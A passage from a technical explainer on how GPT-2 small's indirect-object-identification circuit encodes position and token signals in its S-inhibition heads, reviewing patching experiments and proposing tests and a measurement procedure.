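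Inhibition can also work without dividing the signals among heads. *Talking Heads* reports evidence for just one inhibition head in Pythia-160M, head 6.6, which communicates with mover head 9.5 mainly through a single component. The experiment didn't separate the position signal from the token signal, so the model may rely on only one of them.

How the token signal divides among GPT-2 small's four S-inhibition heads is still unknown. DAS can isolate the signal within their combined output, but the whole-head errors are consistent with head 8.10 carrying most of it or very little. The mean logit difference for each set of heads under each edit would be more useful than the squared errors. On prompts where only the token changes, the drop in that mean would directly measure a head's token effect, without interference from position or variation between prompts.

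## What the position signal encodes and where it comes from

Swapping the first two names of an IOI prompt reverses the position signal, but it changes four things about the first occurrence of the repeated name at once. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" is the fourth token, is six tokens before the second "John", is the second name, and comes after "and". After the swap, it is the second token, is eight tokens before the second "John", is the first name, and comes before "and". The six patching conditions can't show which of these properties the signal encodes, because all 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used join the two names with "and".

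Other prompts could separate them:

| What "position" could mean | Value in the ABB prompt | Value in the BAB prompt | Edit that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position of S1 | Token 4 | Token 2 | Add words before the sentence |
| Distance from S2 back to S1 | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | Add words between the pair of names and S2 |
| Order of the names | Second | First | Mention a third person earlier |
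| Place relative to "and" | After | Before | Replace or move "and" |

In each case, if a signal depends on the edited property, patching the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the edited prompt into the original should make that signal point to the wrong place.

Suppose the source is the sentence above with exactly two extra tokens after "store". The first "John" is then eight tokens before the second, as in the BAB prompt. If the S-inhibition heads pass on the distance, the patched signal should count against Mary. If they pass on the order of the names or the place relative to "and", the patch should change nothing.

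### The heads that supply the signal

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, so some earlier component must bring information about S1 to that token. To find it, Wang and colleagues path patched the route from each earlier head to the S-inhibition heads' values. Four heads had a clear effect, and they work in two ways.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are **duplicate token heads**. They attend from S2 to the earlier occurrence of the same token, S1.

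Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are **induction heads** that attend from S2 to the token just after S1. When "A" appears again after an earlier "A B", induction heads normally raise the logit of "B". They depend on previous token heads, here 2.2 and 4.11, which write at each position what the preceding token was. The position after the first "John" therefore stores the information that it follows "John", and the induction head's query matches that information when "John" appears again.

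These attention patterns also occur with tokens that aren't names. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction pattern. The duplicate token heads also attended strongly to earlier copies of random tokens.

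Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, act through the S-inhibition heads' keys, so they influence how strongly those heads attend to S2. The three heads' attention is more diffuse, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" versions of the duplicate token and induction heads.

The weights of head 3.0 suggest that part of its output signals only that the token has occurred before. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues split this head's output into rank-one pieces, as they did for the S-inhibition heads, and found that two pieces feed the S-inhibition heads far more strongly than the rest. On long random sequences, activations along these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

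The researchers then added vectors from this two-dimensional space to the residual stream at IO or S1, just before the S-inhibition heads. This changed which name the name mover head avoided. A vector that marks a name as repeated can therefore affect the later heads without encoding a position, presumably because the S-inhibition heads read it together with the other information stored at that name. On ordinary prompts, though, these heads read mostly from S2, so information about S1's position must still reach S2.

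### Position passes through these heads, but the name may not

Most of the position signal passes through the duplicate token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts that had an altered position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. If the comparison is with the drop of 4.54 from inverting position alone, the logit difference fell by at least 4.0, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average.

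They also patched in outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions. This had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, which they treated as no change.

That result is weaker evidence about the token signal than it looks. The 8% bound is 0.36 of the same 4.54 drop. Giving the S-inhibition heads a random token signal lowers the logit difference by only 1.10, so an effect just under the bound would be about a third of the token signal's effect. Some of the name information could therefore come through the duplicate token and induction heads without exceeding the published bound.

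The rest takes a shorter route. The residual stream at S2 starts with the embedding of "John", so an S-inhibition head that attends there can copy the name directly. On this account, the token signal means "avoid the name at S2" rather than "avoid the repeated name". An IOI prompt can't distinguish the two, because the name at S2 is always the repeated one.

Detecting the repetition could still matter for the token signal, because it may cause the S-inhibition heads to attend to S2. Patching in different names doesn't test this, since the new subject also appears twice. A direct test would hold the S-inhibition heads' attention fixed and change only the part of their values that comes from the embedding at S2. If the token effect disappeared, no other source of the name would be needed to explain it.

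### Absolute position and distance

GPT-2 small could easily have learned an absolute pointer, because its residual stream includes a position embedding from the start and heads in layer 0 can copy position through their values. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) contrasts this with Gemma 2, whose positional scheme keeps absolute position out of the values. In GPT-2 small, duplicate token head 0.1 could in principle copy S1's position vector directly to S2.

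The S-inhibition heads don't seem to pass on S1's absolute position. Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with longer openings, keeping the distance between S1 and S2 constant. If those outputs encoded an absolute position, they would have pointed to a later token than S1 in the base prompt, and the logit difference should have fallen. It was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it.

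Wang and colleagues expected most of the signal to be the relative position of S1 and S2, a pointer of the form "six tokens back", but acknowledged that they had little evidence for this. The longer opening doesn't change the distance between S1 and S2, the order of the names, or the place relative to "and". The test therefore rules out absolute position but supports all the other candidates in the table equally.

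A distance would also be awkward for the name mover heads to use. They read the signal at END, and "six tokens back from S2" locates S1 only when combined with the position of S2. The number of tokens between S2 and END varies with the template, so a fixed rule couldn't convert the distance from S2 to S1 into the distance from END to S1.

The distance between S1 and S2 also doesn't always determine whether S1 is the first or second name. S1 is eight tokens before S2 both in "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John", where it is the first name, and in "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John", where it is the second. Makelov and colleagues' single direction separated the two orders on a template absent from its training. That would be surprising if the direction mainly encoded distance, since the length of the text between the names and S2 varies so much.

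### Features that depend on "and"

Kissane and colleagues studied the induction heads' output and reached a different conclusion. They used their sparse autoencoder for the attention output of layer 5, which contains head 5.5. At S2, they replaced this output with the autoencoder's sum of features plus an error term that made the reconstruction exact. They then set each feature to zero in turn and recorded the change in logit difference.

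Hundreds of features were active at S2 on at least some prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had a comparatively minor effect, so the autoencoder missed little that mattered here. The same three features stood out when the researchers removed them only from the S-inhibition heads' values, the route Wang and colleagues had identified.

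Two of the features mattered most on BAB prompts and the third on ABB prompts. Kissane and colleagues inspected the text on which each feature was most active and found that all three respond to repeated tokens. The two BAB features seem to respond only when the earlier occurrence came before "and", and the ABB feature only when it came after "and". They describe these inspections as shallow, so the labels are best read as hypotheses.

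They found similar features in layer 6, where head 6.9 is, and in layer 3, where head 3.0 is. They picked out these features because removing them did the most damage, without searching for anything to do with "and". They describe the layer 3 feature as indicating that the earlier occurrence was followed by "and" or "or", but in the examples they print, the earlier word comes just after "and", "or" or "&". The examples must be right if the feature comes from head 3.0. This head reads from S1, and GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, so nothing stored at S1 can depend on the word that comes next.

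The same restriction suggests how the heads' roles might differ. A duplicate token head can pass on the information that S1 came after "and", as in ABB prompts. An induction head reads from the token after S1, which in a BAB prompt is "and" itself. In an ABB prompt it reads from a word such as "went", so information about the "and" two tokens earlier would already have to be stored there, and how it would get there is an open question.

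In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) independently found features related to "and". They traced contributions through sparse features of the attention layers and MLPs on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (BAB) and on the same prompt with the first two names swapped. In the BAB prompt, the second "John" activates an induction feature that raises the logit of "and", although "gave" comes next. Another feature marks "Mary" as something that follows "and", and the features at END retrieve the name marked this way.

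This offers a simple answer to Wang and colleagues' open question of how induction heads, which usually predict the next token, can supply a position signal. If the head predicts "and" after the second "John", John came first in the pair, and if it predicts a verb, John came second. Later heads could use this prediction as a position signal without doing any arithmetic on positions.

The ABB prompt works differently in Ge and colleagues' account. "Mary" activates a feature for people or things likely to be the main topic, and the repeated "John" suppresses retrieval of a name that follows "and". They call this interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on one example of each order. They agree with Kissane and colleagues that the two orders use different features, even though a single direction later in the model can separate them.

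### Testing the hypothesis without the autoencoders

Kissane and colleagues then tested the hypothesis by ordinary patching, so that the result wouldn't depend on how they had labelled the features. They replaced the full attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from an edited prompt. To score each patch, they used the share of the logit difference that survives, compared with setting the same outputs to zero:

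$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{zeroed}}{\text{unpatched} - \text{zeroed}}$$

One experiment replaced every name in the source prompt with a random one, added filler such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and added more filler between S1 and S2. These changes alter the token signal, the absolute position and the distance between S1 and S2, but the repeated name stays on the same side of "and". Patching from this prompt recovered 93% of the logit difference.

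In the other experiment, they changed only "and" to "alongside". The names, their order and every distance stayed the same, yet the patch recovered only about 43%. Five other replacements gave similar results:

| Replacement for "and" | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 44% |
| a comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

The 93% result is strong evidence against distance as the main content of these two layers. It doesn't quite rule distance out, because the patch left duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 unchanged, and they could still have supplied the original distance. Patching the S-inhibition heads themselves from prompts with filler between S1 and S2 would settle the question, as the longer openings did for absolute position.

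The result of replacing "and" is harder to interpret. Kissane and colleagues conclude that it falsifies the alternative hypothesis that the signal means something like "second name in the sentence", whatever word joins the names. Such a signal should have survived the change completely, and in layers 5 and 6 it clearly didn't. But the model may represent the order of the names and use "and" to work it out. "Mary including John went to the store" is an odd sentence, and a model that recognises pairs of names by their grammar might fail to recognise this one.

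The signal also can't depend only on the word "and", because "plus" recovers more than twice as much as "including". If only the word mattered, all six replacements should do about equally badly. The layer 3 feature also responds to "or" and "&". The signal may depend on whether the model treats the names as a joined pair, with "and" as the most common cue. The model also has to pick out the right "and", since the template about a long argument contains another one after both names. "Before or after 'and'" must therefore refer to the one between the names.

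A score of zero means that the layers write nothing at S2, which is different from a reversed position signal. A score of 43% therefore fits a weakened signal better than one that points to the wrong name. Swapping the two names in the source prompt would give a useful comparison, and that score could be well below zero.

Reporting the two orders separately would also help. In a BAB prompt, the induction heads attend directly to the changed word, so "alongside" may lead them to send the S-inhibition heads an unfamiliar signal. In an ABB prompt, they attend to the verb, and the changed word affects them only indirectly. If nearly all of the loss came from BAB prompts, the experiment would mostly show what induction heads copy, and it would be much weaker evidence that ABB prompts rely on "and".

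### Could the signal still be order?

The best evidence that the position signal encodes order comes from tasks with more than two candidates. A signal for "before or after 'and'" would have only two values, but *Talking Heads* steered a name mover head to any of several items in its list experiments. On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition, and they attend from commas to earlier items. To be useful in long lists, a head would need a signal closer to "first, second, third".

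However, the list experiments set the S-inhibition heads' signal by hand, so they don't show what these heads write when the sentence contains two names. The two findings may be compatible, because the name mover heads could read a general code for place in a list, while the earlier heads set that code for a pair of names according to which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter, and there seems to be no newer direct test in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues define the position variable as "first or second" in their benchmark, but every swap in it also changes which side of "and" the name is on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) repeats the original description of the circuit. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a small model trained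 only on this task still reaches about 70% accuracy without positional embeddings. That model learned a different circuit from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-2 small.

Of the four meanings, absolute position is ruled out and distance is very unlikely. Position relative to "and" has the best support, at least for what the induction layers write, though "role in a joined pair" may be a more accurate description than position relative to that word. The S-inhibition heads may still pass the information on as order.

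Moving "and" would be a cleaner test than replacing it. In "When Mary met John and went to town, John gave a drink to", the first "John" is still the fourth token, six tokens before S2, and still the second name, but it now comes just before "and" instead of just after it. An experimenter could patch the S-inhibition heads' outputs from this sentence into the ordinary prompt in which Mary and John go to the store. If the heads pass on the order of the names, the model should still avoid the second name. If they pass on whether the name came before or after "and", the position signal should steer the model away from Mary.

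## How the balance of the signals changes with the prompt template

The published coefficients, 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the token, are averages over one set of prompts, in which Wang and colleagues pooled 15 templates and both name orders. No one has published the same fit for a single template, for ABB and BAB prompts separately, or for different distances between the two mentions of the subject. Indirect evidence suggests that the order of the names matters more than the wording. Prompts that repeat both names weaken the model's preference for IO, sometimes severely, but they are a poor way to compare the two signals.

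### What the averages cover

The 15 templates are similar. In all of them, "and" joins exactly two names, and only one name repeats, as the subject of the last clause. Six begin with "Then", and five say that the pair went to some place. The distance between S1 and S2 also varies little, from 8 to 12 tokens in the BAB versions and two tokens less in the ABB versions.

Mueller and colleagues used 43 templates for their refit. Dividing each coefficient by the unpatched logit difference that its own formula predicts makes the two fits easier to compare:

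| Prompts | Position | Token | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 templates (2022) | 65% | 28% | 8% |
| 43 templates (2025) | 71% | 27% | 2% |

The token's share is almost the same in both. One figure for position on a single template comes from Makelov and colleagues, who tested their patches on sentences about two people working together. Replacing the whole residual stream at END with its value for the other name order removed 123.6% of the logit difference. Reversing a signal removes twice its contribution, so position contributed about 62%. That patch replaced more than the four heads' output, but the result is close to the averages in the table.

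Individual templates could still differ a lot. If the position share varied between templates with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, averages over 15 and 43 templates would typically differ by only $20\sqrt{1/15+1/43}\approx 6$ points, which is about the gap in the table.

The balance of the signals also can't be inferred from the size of the unpatched logit difference, because two templates could have the same total with different balances. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) uses a single wording, in which two people went to a place and one gave something away, and reports a mean logit difference of 3.73, close to the 3.56 for the original mixture.

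### Order matters more than wording

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) come closest to a comparison by template in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They used 15 wordings in both name orders and traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model got right. For each important head, they split what the head reads into contributions, one for each pair of an earlier component and a direction. They then removed the largest contributions until the head stopped attending to its target. The removed contributions make up the circuit, and two prompts count as similar if their circuits share many contributions.

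GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABB group and a BAB group, with no clear grouping by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits instead formed many small groups based on wording, so a result about templates in one model may not hold in another.

In GPT-2 small, the signals that reach name mover 9.9 at END differ sharply between the two orders. When Franco and colleagues added up these signals in a typical circuit for each order, the two sums pointed in partly opposite directions. A position signal that uses one direction and changes sign with the order would produce this opposition. It would not explain the separate groups, because the comparison records which components and directions matter but not their sign.

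The templates may also differ in the features involved. In the BAB example, four heads mark "Kelly" in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" with a feature that a language model labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at END, and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". The features in the ABB example had vaguer labels about structure and repetition.

Some of this contrast may come from the tracing method, which identifies contributions that raise attention to IO. In a BAB prompt, the second name is IO, so a signal about the second name can raise that attention directly. In an ABB prompt, the second name is S1, and the signal works by lowering S1's score. This has little effect on attention to IO if S1 already gets little attention, so the same signal could appear in the trace for BAB prompts but not in the one for ABB prompts.

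Franco and colleagues print ten examples of the text on which the link from 8.6 to 9.9 is strongest. Most are code or formulas in which "Y" follows "X" or an item numbered 2 follows one numbered 1, and few contain "and". This supports the possibility that the position signal from the S-inhibition heads carries order, even if earlier heads use "and" to work it out. But the labels come from language models, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The traces also don't show how much of the logit difference depends on each signal, so the two orders could use different directions and still have the same coefficients.

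### When the indirect object repeats too

Wang and colleagues summarised the circuit as an algorithm that finds all the names, removes any that repeat and outputs the one that remains. If both names repeat, the algorithm removes both, leaving no basis for choosing between them. The passages mentioned earlier that add a sentence about Mary test this case, and those that add a sentence about John serve as a control.

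| Extra mention | Logit difference | Mean probability of IO | S scored above IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The drop to 1.23 may look like the failure of one of the signals, but a pure token signal and a pure position signal predict nearly the same drop. Suppose that a share $w$ of what the S-inhibition heads pass on comes from S2 and the rest comes from the second "Mary". If they pass on only names, the output is $w$ parts "avoid John" and $1-w$ parts "avoid Mary". If they pass on only positions, it is $w$ parts "avoid John's place" and $1-w$ parts "avoid Mary's place". In both cases, the two parts oppose each other and leave $w-(1-w)=2w-1$ of the usual signal. With the coefficients from the original fit,

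$$\text{logit difference} \approx 0.28 + 3.30\,(2w-1)$$

A logit difference of 1.23 corresponds to $w\approx0.64$. The difference would be 0.28 if the heads treated every repeated name alike ($w=0.5$), and would stay near 3.55 if they used S2 alone. The result therefore measures how the heads divide their attention and does not support either signal over the other.

A pure token signal should cause a somewhat larger drop, because it would lower the name mover heads' attention to both mentions of Mary, while a signal against her place in the pair would not affect the second mention. Patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the same passage with two new names would test this more directly, because those outputs would keep the position information but carry no relevant token signal.

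The result of the control with an extra mention of the subject is easier to explain with a token signal. Every later "John" supplies the same signal to avoid "John", so the logit difference should change little if the signal is purely about the token. A pure position signal could weaken, because the last "John" now has two earlier mentions to point to and only one is in the opening pair. The logit difference rose slightly. This is evidence against a signal that points only to the most recent mention, but a position signal could still explain the result if the S-inhibition heads also attend to the middle "John", whose only earlier mention is in that pair.

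### Why the original circuit does better than the model

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) examines prompts that mention the indirect object two or three times. It compares the whole model with the original circuit, which keeps the outputs of the 26 heads only at the positions where Wang and colleagues found them to matter and replaces all other attention head outputs with averages.

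| Mentions of IO | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 |

The circuit does better than the model on these prompts, even though a circuit that carried out the three-step algorithm should fail on them. A third mention of IO improves the circuit's result but makes the model's worse.

Nainani and colleagues call their explanation "S2 Hacking", meaning that some S-inhibition heads attend to S2 more strongly in the circuit than in the whole model. This probably happens because the circuit is defined to keep the duplicate token and induction heads' output at S2 but replace their output at the second "Mary" with an average. The replacement removes the information that "Mary" has repeated, which leaves S2 as the obvious position to attend to. The circuit's high score is therefore weak evidence about how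 the model handles two repeated names.

In the whole model, heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend predominantly to S2 when the prompt contains a second "Mary". Head 8.10 also attends more to S2 than to the second "Mary", while head 8.6 divides its attention between them.

This could change the balance of the signals as well as their strength, because head 8.6 seemed to carry about 44% of the position signal in the benchmark data. If it attended equally to both names, its position contributions would cancel, lowering the logit difference by about $0.44\times2.31=1.0$. The total drop is 1.4, from about 3.55 to 2.12. The loss would be mainly in the position signal if head 8.6 carries little of the token signal, but no one has measured how much it carries.

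The order of the names has a large effect on these prompts too. With the indirect object mentioned twice, the model's logit difference is 2.829 when IO comes first in the pair and 1.199 when S does. Half the gap is about 0.8, equivalent to a bias toward the first name nearly as large as the token coefficient. Nainani and colleagues also find that previous token head 2.2 favours the first name, which is consistent with the direction of the gap. The order may also help explain why Wang and colleagues found a much larger drop. The example they print has the subject first, and their 1.23 is close to the 1.199 for that order.

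### An incidental repetition

An experiment from 2026 repeated the indirect object's name in a place where it didn't refer to a person. For example, John and Mary went either to "Mary Park" or to a park with a neutral name, such as "Cedar Park", and then John gave a drink to someone. The experiment used 128 matched pairs of prompts, made from eight templates and 16 pairs of names.

The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average. IO outscored S in 94.5% of prompts, compared with 95.4% for the neutral parks, a difference of about one prompt in 128. But the duplicate token heads did respond to the repetition, directing 53–57% of their attention from the park's "Mary" to the earlier one, about as much as they do for a repeated subject. Most of the S-inhibition heads' attention stayed on S2, although two heads shifted a noticeable amount to the park.

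A token signal that meant "avoid every repeated name", or a position signal that meant "avoid the place of every repeated name", should have counted against Mary as much as against John. Either one would have removed most of the model's preference, so the result is strong evidence against both. If the signals contain only what the S-inhibition heads pick up at S2, we should see almost no change with either a pure token signal or a pure position signal. Assuming the usual coefficients apply, by the formula above a drop of 0.23 means that only about 3.5% of the signal came from the park.

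The S-inhibition heads must therefore attend to the repeated name themselves, even when earlier heads have detected the repetition. They attend to it much more when "Mary" is the subject of its own sentence than when it is part of a place name. This fits the earlier suggestion that the token signal means "avoid the name at S2".

The drop varied considerably across the matched pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.84. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.38 for the mean drop, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because the pairs share templates and names. The experiment didn't use patching, so it can't show how much of the small drop came from each signal.

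### More than two candidates

When a prompt has three candidates, a signal to avoid the first or the second still leaves two. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied such a case in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Each prompt gives a solved example, then lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

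On this task, GPT-2 medium's inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one, and slightly hurt the model's performance. They didn't reliably produce either a token signal or a position signal. A pure token signal would extend naturally to this task, because the heads could write "avoid black" and "avoid yellow" together. Position would be harder to use, because the signal would need at least three values and a single direction can't easily favour the middle item over both ends.

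Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 81.5%. A negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. When they also forced one to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy reached 93.7% with no new mistakes. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the mechanism in the name task.

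This shows that later heads can use a signal against two candidates at once, but it doesn't show whether the signal encodes the candidates' tokens or their positions. A head that attends to "black" can pick up both the token and its position. Patching in the heads' outputs from a prompt with three different colours, while keeping the requested object in the same position, would separate the two.

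GPT-2 small's inhibition heads also seem to exclude several items at once. In the list experiments in *Talking Heads*, they attended to all the repeated objects, while the model was strongly biased towards the last item. Even after the researchers set the position signal by hand, accuracy with eight objects reached only about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four. A single position coefficient can't describe such a task, because it would hide differences between the first, middle and last items.

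### Measuring the balance on a new template

The following procedure adapts the original experiment to a new two-name template.

1. **Write the template in both name orders.** Use the same single-token names in every template, since the token signal may work better for some names than for others. Report the logit difference and how often IO outscores S before patching. If you discard prompts that the model gets wrong, report the results without that filter as well.

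2. **Build the six conditions.** Use the same edits as in the original experiment. If the template doesn't join the names with "and", spell out what the swap changes, because replacing that word can weaken the position signal.

3. **Check where the heads attend.** Measure each S-inhibition head's attention from END to S2 in the base and edited prompts. The average over the four heads was 0.51 on the original prompts. If a head also attends to another repeated name, its output mixes two names and two places, and the labels for the conditions no longer describe it well. If none of the four attends to S2, repeat the path patching to find out which heads do the job on this template.

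4. **Fit each prompt separately.** Patch all six conditions into every base prompt, and apply the earlier least-squares formulas to that prompt's six logit differences. The constant $c$ is their mean. The averages over all prompts are the coefficients of the usual fit, and the individual values show how much the effects vary. Average ABB and BAB prompts separately too. Within one order, the algebra for attention scores leaves an extra term, the base part of the query times the difference between the two places. This is a general preference for the first or second name. To a first approximation it is the same in all six conditions, so it changes $c$ but not the other two coefficients.

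5. **Normalise the coefficients.** Divide them by the unpatched logit difference, averaged over both orders so that a preference for the first name doesn't distort the comparison. The ratio of position to token is less reliable because small errors in the token coefficient change it a lot. With a position coefficient of 2.31, a token coefficient of 0.99 ± 0.3 would put the ratio anywhere from 1.8 to 3.3.

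6. **Give error bars that account for shared names.** Resample whole name pairs, keeping all the prompts that use the same two names together. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar precaution when it splits 60,000 prompts into training and validation sets by name pair. The model made only 640 errors on those prompts, so a sample of 200 would contain about two, far too few to study failures.

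If the six results for a prompt varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.1, the token coefficient for one prompt would have a standard deviation of 0.55. With 200 prompts, the standard error would then be about 0.04, although shared names would probably increase it. That is precise enough to compare two particular templates. Supporting a claim about a type of template, such as those without "and", requires several templates of that type and error bars computed by also resampling the templates.
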